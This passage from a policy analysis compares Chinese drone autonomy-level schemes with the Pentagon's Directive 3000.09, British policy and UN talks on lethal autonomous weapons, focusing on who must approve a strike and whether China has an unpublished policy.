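The other change would have specified that these weapons are "designed to be used to kill people" and capable of doing so. This is narrower than China's 2022 paper, which based lethality on the weapon's payload and means. A drone designed to destroy radars can kill the radar's crew, but its maker could say it was not designed to kill people. Russia and the United States also wanted the text to include lethality, but their wording concerned death or lethal force rather than design.

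The group adopted neither of China's proposed changes. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the description depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on what a weapon is designed for. The chair also confirmed that a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the machine decides which ones to attack. The 50 drones hunting launchers would fit this description even with a recall button.

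The group adopted its report by consensus that day, according to the United Nations, so China could have blocked the text but did not. China's acceptance doesn't show that it has given up the five characteristics as a test for a ban. The text allows the description to be changed later, including to exclude particular kinds of weapon.

Chinese diplomats have not become more hostile to military AI in general. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Shen called the military use of AI "an irreversible trend". That November, the treaty's review conference agreed to work on an instrument within two years, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that opposition from large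 arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement, and that it left open whether the new rules would be binding.

China and the United States may also have reached an understanding outside the treaty. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so human involvement could mean approving each strike, monitoring the weapon and being able to recall it, or only giving the order to launch.

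## The Chinese schemes compared with each other and with Western frameworks

The table lists the main Chinese schemes by date. The car standard represents the civil scales, none of which covers weapons.

| Scheme and issuer | What it grades | Grades | Single machine or group | Where weapons appear | Who must approve a strike | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2011 (Beihang University, AVIC) | Pilot behaviour that a drone can take over | 9 | Both | Levels have military names | Not specified | Research paper |
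| Wang and Liu, 2012 (Shenyang Institute of Automation) | Maturity of each function | 9 per function | Single machine | Attack spoke | Not specified | Research paper |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2012 (Northwestern Polytechnical University, Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute) | Control authority as combat unfolds | Not given | Single drone | Combat stages | Not specified | Research paper |
| Li Jiafu, 2018 (*China Military Science*) | How a person controls a drone | 3 | Single drone | Conditions for a strike | A human must act in two of the three categories | Military journal article |
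| Driving automation, 2021 (national standard) | Who drives and who handles failures | 6 | Single vehicle | Nowhere | Does not apply | Recommended standard |
| Hua Ji, 2023 | Division of work between people and machines | 3 | Either | Not separately | Not specified | Published proposal |
| Yan and Liu, 2023 (PLA Air Force Engineering University) | Ability to carry out ground attacks | 5 | Single up to III, group above | Every grade | Humans keep an undefined "final" decision | Research paper |
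| Command-and-control society, 2025 | How well a group works together | 3 | Group | Part of motion control, but not scored | Left to the user | Voluntary group standard |

No public evidence shows that any of these schemes binds the PLA.

The engineers' schemes mostly grade drones by ability. A drone gets a higher level when it can fly, search, replan, cooperate or attack with less help, and requiring it to get permission before firing doesn't lower that level. Only Li's scheme makes a human action a condition of a strike.

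This difference depends more on a scheme's purpose than on its author's employer. Yan and Liu work for the PLA and grade a weapon, but they score 19 abilities and cover human control in a general statement about the final decision. An engineer can test whether a drone finds nine launchers out of ten, but permission to fire depends on orders that may change between flights, so someone comparing products has good reason to leave it out.

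Zhang and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches, because they adjust a drone's authority during combat. But their abstract doesn't separate authority to manoeuvre from authority to fire. Li's rule is one author's argument from 2018, and none of the later schemes in the table adopts it.

The schemes don't agree on how many grades to use, but their focus has moved from developing technology to missions, and then to the results of whole groups.

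### Why an American panel rejected autonomy levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, published in 2012, the same year as Wang and Liu's cobweb model, recommended giving up autonomy levels altogether. A Defense Science Board task force wrote the report after reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels. The board advises the Pentagon independently, and its recommendation was not binding.

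The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. It thought they were neglecting proven functions, such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing the radio link, partly because operators didn't trust the machines to work as intended. It objected that autonomy levels led to bad designs, which is a different complaint from saying that they don't show who may fire.

One problem was that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. If a programme has to raise a drone from level 4 to level 5, its engineers will work on the drone's software, even if the mission depends more on whether the operator can tell what the drone is doing. American planners set targets of this kind in 2001. The task force believed that using levels as a roadmap had produced separate functions instead of systems that could cope with surprises.

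Assigning a level also implies that a machine has a single level for a whole mission, although its level may differ between functions and phases. The Defense Science Board saw autonomy as a continuum, from human control of every decision to high-level supervision of a machine that does most of the work.

As a replacement, the task force proposed that designers examine a system from three angles:

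- **The people involved.** A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander have different jobs, and designers should decide which parts of each job to give to a computer.
- **The phases of the mission.** The division of work can change when the weather worsens, a new target appears or there is less time to respond.
- **The trade-offs.** For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones, and a wider view of the battlefield may overload people with data and slow their decisions.

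Suppose four drones are searching for radars, and new software lets one operator fly all of them. This saves three operators, but the team leader must now notice when two drones report the same radar, and the commander needs to know which reports a person has checked. A higher autonomy level for the drones would reflect the improvement in flying but not this extra work.

The task force's logical objections to autonomy levels are stronger than its historical claim that levels caused poor designs. A drone can clearly perform several functions under different degrees of control. The historical claim is harder to show because the Pentagon had also rushed many unmanned systems into war without enough training, testing or time to work out how to use them, and the task force itself blamed the rush for many of the problems.

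The task force's criticism applies to some Chinese schemes more than others. Yan and Liu's scale and the command-and-control society's standard each produce one overall grade, so both have the problem it described. The cobweb avoids part of that problem by grading functions separately, and Zhang and colleagues avoid part of it by changing a drone's authority during a mission. Li's scale focuses on the relationship between person and machine, as the task force wanted, but gives the whole drone a single label.

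The three angles don't require a person to approve a strike either. However, a designer who followed the advice would have to record whether the operator, the commander or the computer approves a strike, and in which phase of the mission, details that an autonomy level can leave unstated.

Chinese researchers knew of the report, which at least one Chinese article lists as a reference, together with the American ALFUS framework and the Pentagon's 2005 and 2013 plans for unmanned systems. The citation doesn't show that the researchers who cited it accepted or even discussed its advice. In 2024, the Shenyang fighter designers called for a framework that considers each phase of combat. Their proposal resembles the report's advice, but their more likely model is the Mitchell Institute's framework. Zhang and colleagues linked authority to combat stages in the same year as the American report, so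 they probably reached the idea independently.

Not all Americans followed the advice either. The Mitchell Institute proposed new five-step scales in 2022, and engineers still use the vocabulary of ALFUS. SAE International, an engineering standards body, reaffirmed its recommended practice *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* in 2019 and gave it "stabilized" status in June 2025. American engineers had therefore not dropped the idea of levels when Chinese engineers kept working on it after 2012.

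### The Pentagon's weapons policy

Four months after the task force's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. The current public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The table applies the directive's three categories to the radar-hunting drone.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Attacks a radar, or a specific group of radars, that the operator has selected |
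| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, with an operator able to intervene | Selects and attacks a radar unless the operator stops it |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Selects and attacks a radar with no further human input |

Under the Pentagon's definitions, a simple drone can be autonomous and a sophisticated one semi-autonomous, so the categories don't rank drones by technical progress. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and destroy radars since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under these definitions, according to Just Security.

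Weapons in all three categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it may then operate without manual control or human approval of each strike. According to its *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although some news reports have claimed that it does.

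"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. In a 2016 statement, American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both a naval gun that shoots down missiles and a drone over a city, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

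Some of the other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. For example, if a commander allows a drone to attack radars in one valley until noon, the drone shouldn't follow a radar lorry into the next valley at one o'clock.

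The Chinese command-and-control society's planning standard has a comparable fallback for drones that can't find a new route, but not for attacks.

The Pentagon also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The controls should show which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

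#### Approval of the weapon

Most US autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

These officials approve types of weapons, not individual strikes. Once they have approved a radar-hunting drone, a commander could send it out a hundred times without asking them again. Their review is still an important check because it also applies when engineers make an existing semi-autonomous weapon autonomous. Even a small software change that removed the drone's human approval step would generally require the full review.

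An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change beyond what the original approval covered. None of the Chinese schemes has a comparable procedure, and under most of them such a change would not affect the drone's grade.

Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles are exempt from senior review only if they select objects, such as missiles and drones, rather than people as targets. The 2023 text gives a similar exemption to supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels.

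The policy excludes some machines that can kill without a human decision, such as mines. It also excludes unguided munitions, cyber weapons and unarmed drones, no matter how autonomous the drones are.

#### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 wording may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, required an updated version by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review it every year to keep up with AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, notes that the policy had no fixed revision schedule before.

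The memorandum directs the Pentagon to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that systems in use should be controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability. The published goals would permit a rule that each strike be approved, but they don't require one.

Congress may also set rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a framework in June that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so the framework is unlikely to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons much, even if it becomes law.

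CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that connects the steps of an attack as well as the machine that fires. Suppose software at a headquarters ranks 40 possible radars, an officer accepts the top ten after a glance, and ten drones each attack their assigned radar. The drones are semi-autonomous because a person selected their targets, even though the software did most of the selecting.

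The Chinese command-and-control society's standards describe this kind of software in much more detail than the Pentagon's three categories do, but they don't require anyone to approve its choices.

### Britain's version

America's allies don't all use the Pentagon's wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. A general commitment to human judgment doesn't specify what a junior officer should check before accepting a target proposed by a computer. Formal doctrine doesn't yet provide procedures for military units, so The Cove offers five drafts.

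The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. For example, a commander might restrict a radar-hunting drone to one valley, one hour and one type of radar, then let it attack without further approval.

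British and US policies therefore use different phrases but permit much the same arrangement. Neither policy always requires approval of each strike. Li's middle category does, so it is stricter on this point, although it was proposed in a journal article and is not official policy.

### The same drone on Chinese and American scales

The American counterpart of Chen and colleagues' nine levels is the ACL scale, from which they were derived. The nine levels are an engineering scale, whereas the Pentagon's directive is a defence ministry's policy, so comparing the two doesn't show that Americans care about human control and the Chinese don't.

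The next table gives a lone radar-hunting drone's grade before and after its commander removes the need for approval. Before the change, the drone sends the operator a picture of each radar and waits for approval. After it, the drone attacks any radar on a list, and nobody can stop it.

| Scheme | Waits for approval | Attacks any listed radar |
|---|---|---|
| ACL (United States) | Level 4 at most | Level 4 at most |
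| ALFUS (United States) | Slightly less human independence | Slightly more |
| Mitchell Institute (United States) | Level unaffected, and a human consents | Level unaffected, but human consent is doubtful |
| Wang and Liu (China) | Same attack grade | Same attack grade |
| Yan and Liu (China) | Same grade | Same grade |
| Li Jiafu (China) | Human on the loop | No category fits |
| Pentagon directive (United States) | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, so senior review normally applies |

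What an unmanned system is permitted to do has little or no effect on its autonomy level on Chinese or American technical scales. Chinese engineers adapted several of their scales from American ones, which already left out the authority to fire.

The main difference between the two countries is that the United States also publishes a weapons policy. American engineers can leave firing authority out of an autonomy scale because that policy covers it. Chinese engineers may rely on a similar document, but none is publicly known.

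### Looking for a Chinese equivalent

A Chinese counterpart to the directive would have to come from an authority such as the Central Military Commission, apply to the PLA, and set out who decides on the use of autonomous weapons. Kania knew of no such document in April 2020. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's April 2025 report found that high-level strategy texts did not discuss autonomy, which is consistent with Kania's account but doesn't rule out a separate policy. It is therefore well supported that China had no public equivalent in 2020. It probably still has none in 2026, but that is less certain.

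China's 2022 paper for the United Nations is the nearest public equivalent to the American policy on autonomous weapons. Its conditions for "acceptable" weapons are, as written, stricter than the American policy, which allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises. But it proposes rules for states to adopt. It doesn't name any Chinese official who must approve a weapon, require the PLA to test one, or explain what a unit should do when it loses contact with its drones.

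#### Secrecy

The PLA may have a rule that it keeps secret. Armed forces have good reasons to hide when their weapons may fire. For example, an enemy who knew that Chinese drones always wait for permission would have a strong incentive to jam their links. The United States publishes its general policy but withholds some details that would help an enemy predict how a particular weapon will behave.

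The US government also has reasons to publish its policy that apply less to the Chinese government. Congress debates the policy, companies need to know what they may build, and news organisations question officials about it. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the government had adequate safeguards. The PLA answers to the Communist Party and faces much less such public pressure.

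If a secret rule exists, Chinese engineers might follow it without citing it. The step in Yan and Liu's diagram for confirming permission could come from such a rule. It could equally be their own idea, since they don't base their case for human control on a regulation.

#### An unsettled policy

The other possibility is that China's leaders haven't decided on a general rule. Pollpeter and Kerrigan saw the disagreements among military authors as a sign that official thinking was unsettled, and in 2026 *China Military Science* was still publishing different views on how far to automate decisions.

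Public debate is only moderate evidence for this, because people can argue about a policy that already exists. The United States has had a written rule since 2012, and Americans still dispute what "appropriate" judgment means. Chinese authors may also be discussing wars 20 years away while officers already follow firm instructions for their current drones. The disagreements would be stronger evidence if the authors were proposing different rules for the same weapon.

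China may also have chosen to keep its options open. A strict published rule would limit what the PLA could later do without embarrassment, and a permissive one would weaken China's position at the United Nations. Outsiders would find it hard to tell deliberate silence from indecision.

#### Which explanation is more likely

The silence is consistent with all of these explanations, so it does little to help choose between them. The best explanation is probably a combination. Any force with armed drones needs instructions on who may fire them, and the PLA likely has these for particular weapons and keeps them secret. It could have such instructions without having agreed on a general policy for autonomous weapons, and the range of opinion in its journals makes the lack of an agreed policy somewhat more likely.

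A leaked operating manual that required approval for one type of drone would fit this explanation, because the rule might cover only that weapon. A general order from the Central Military Commission, particularly an old one, would be strong evidence against it, because such an order would show that the PLA had settled its policy but not disclosed it.

Even if China published a policy, outsiders would still be uncertain about what the PLA actually uses, as they are about the American military. Just Security knew of no reports that the American military had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon had not directly denied it.
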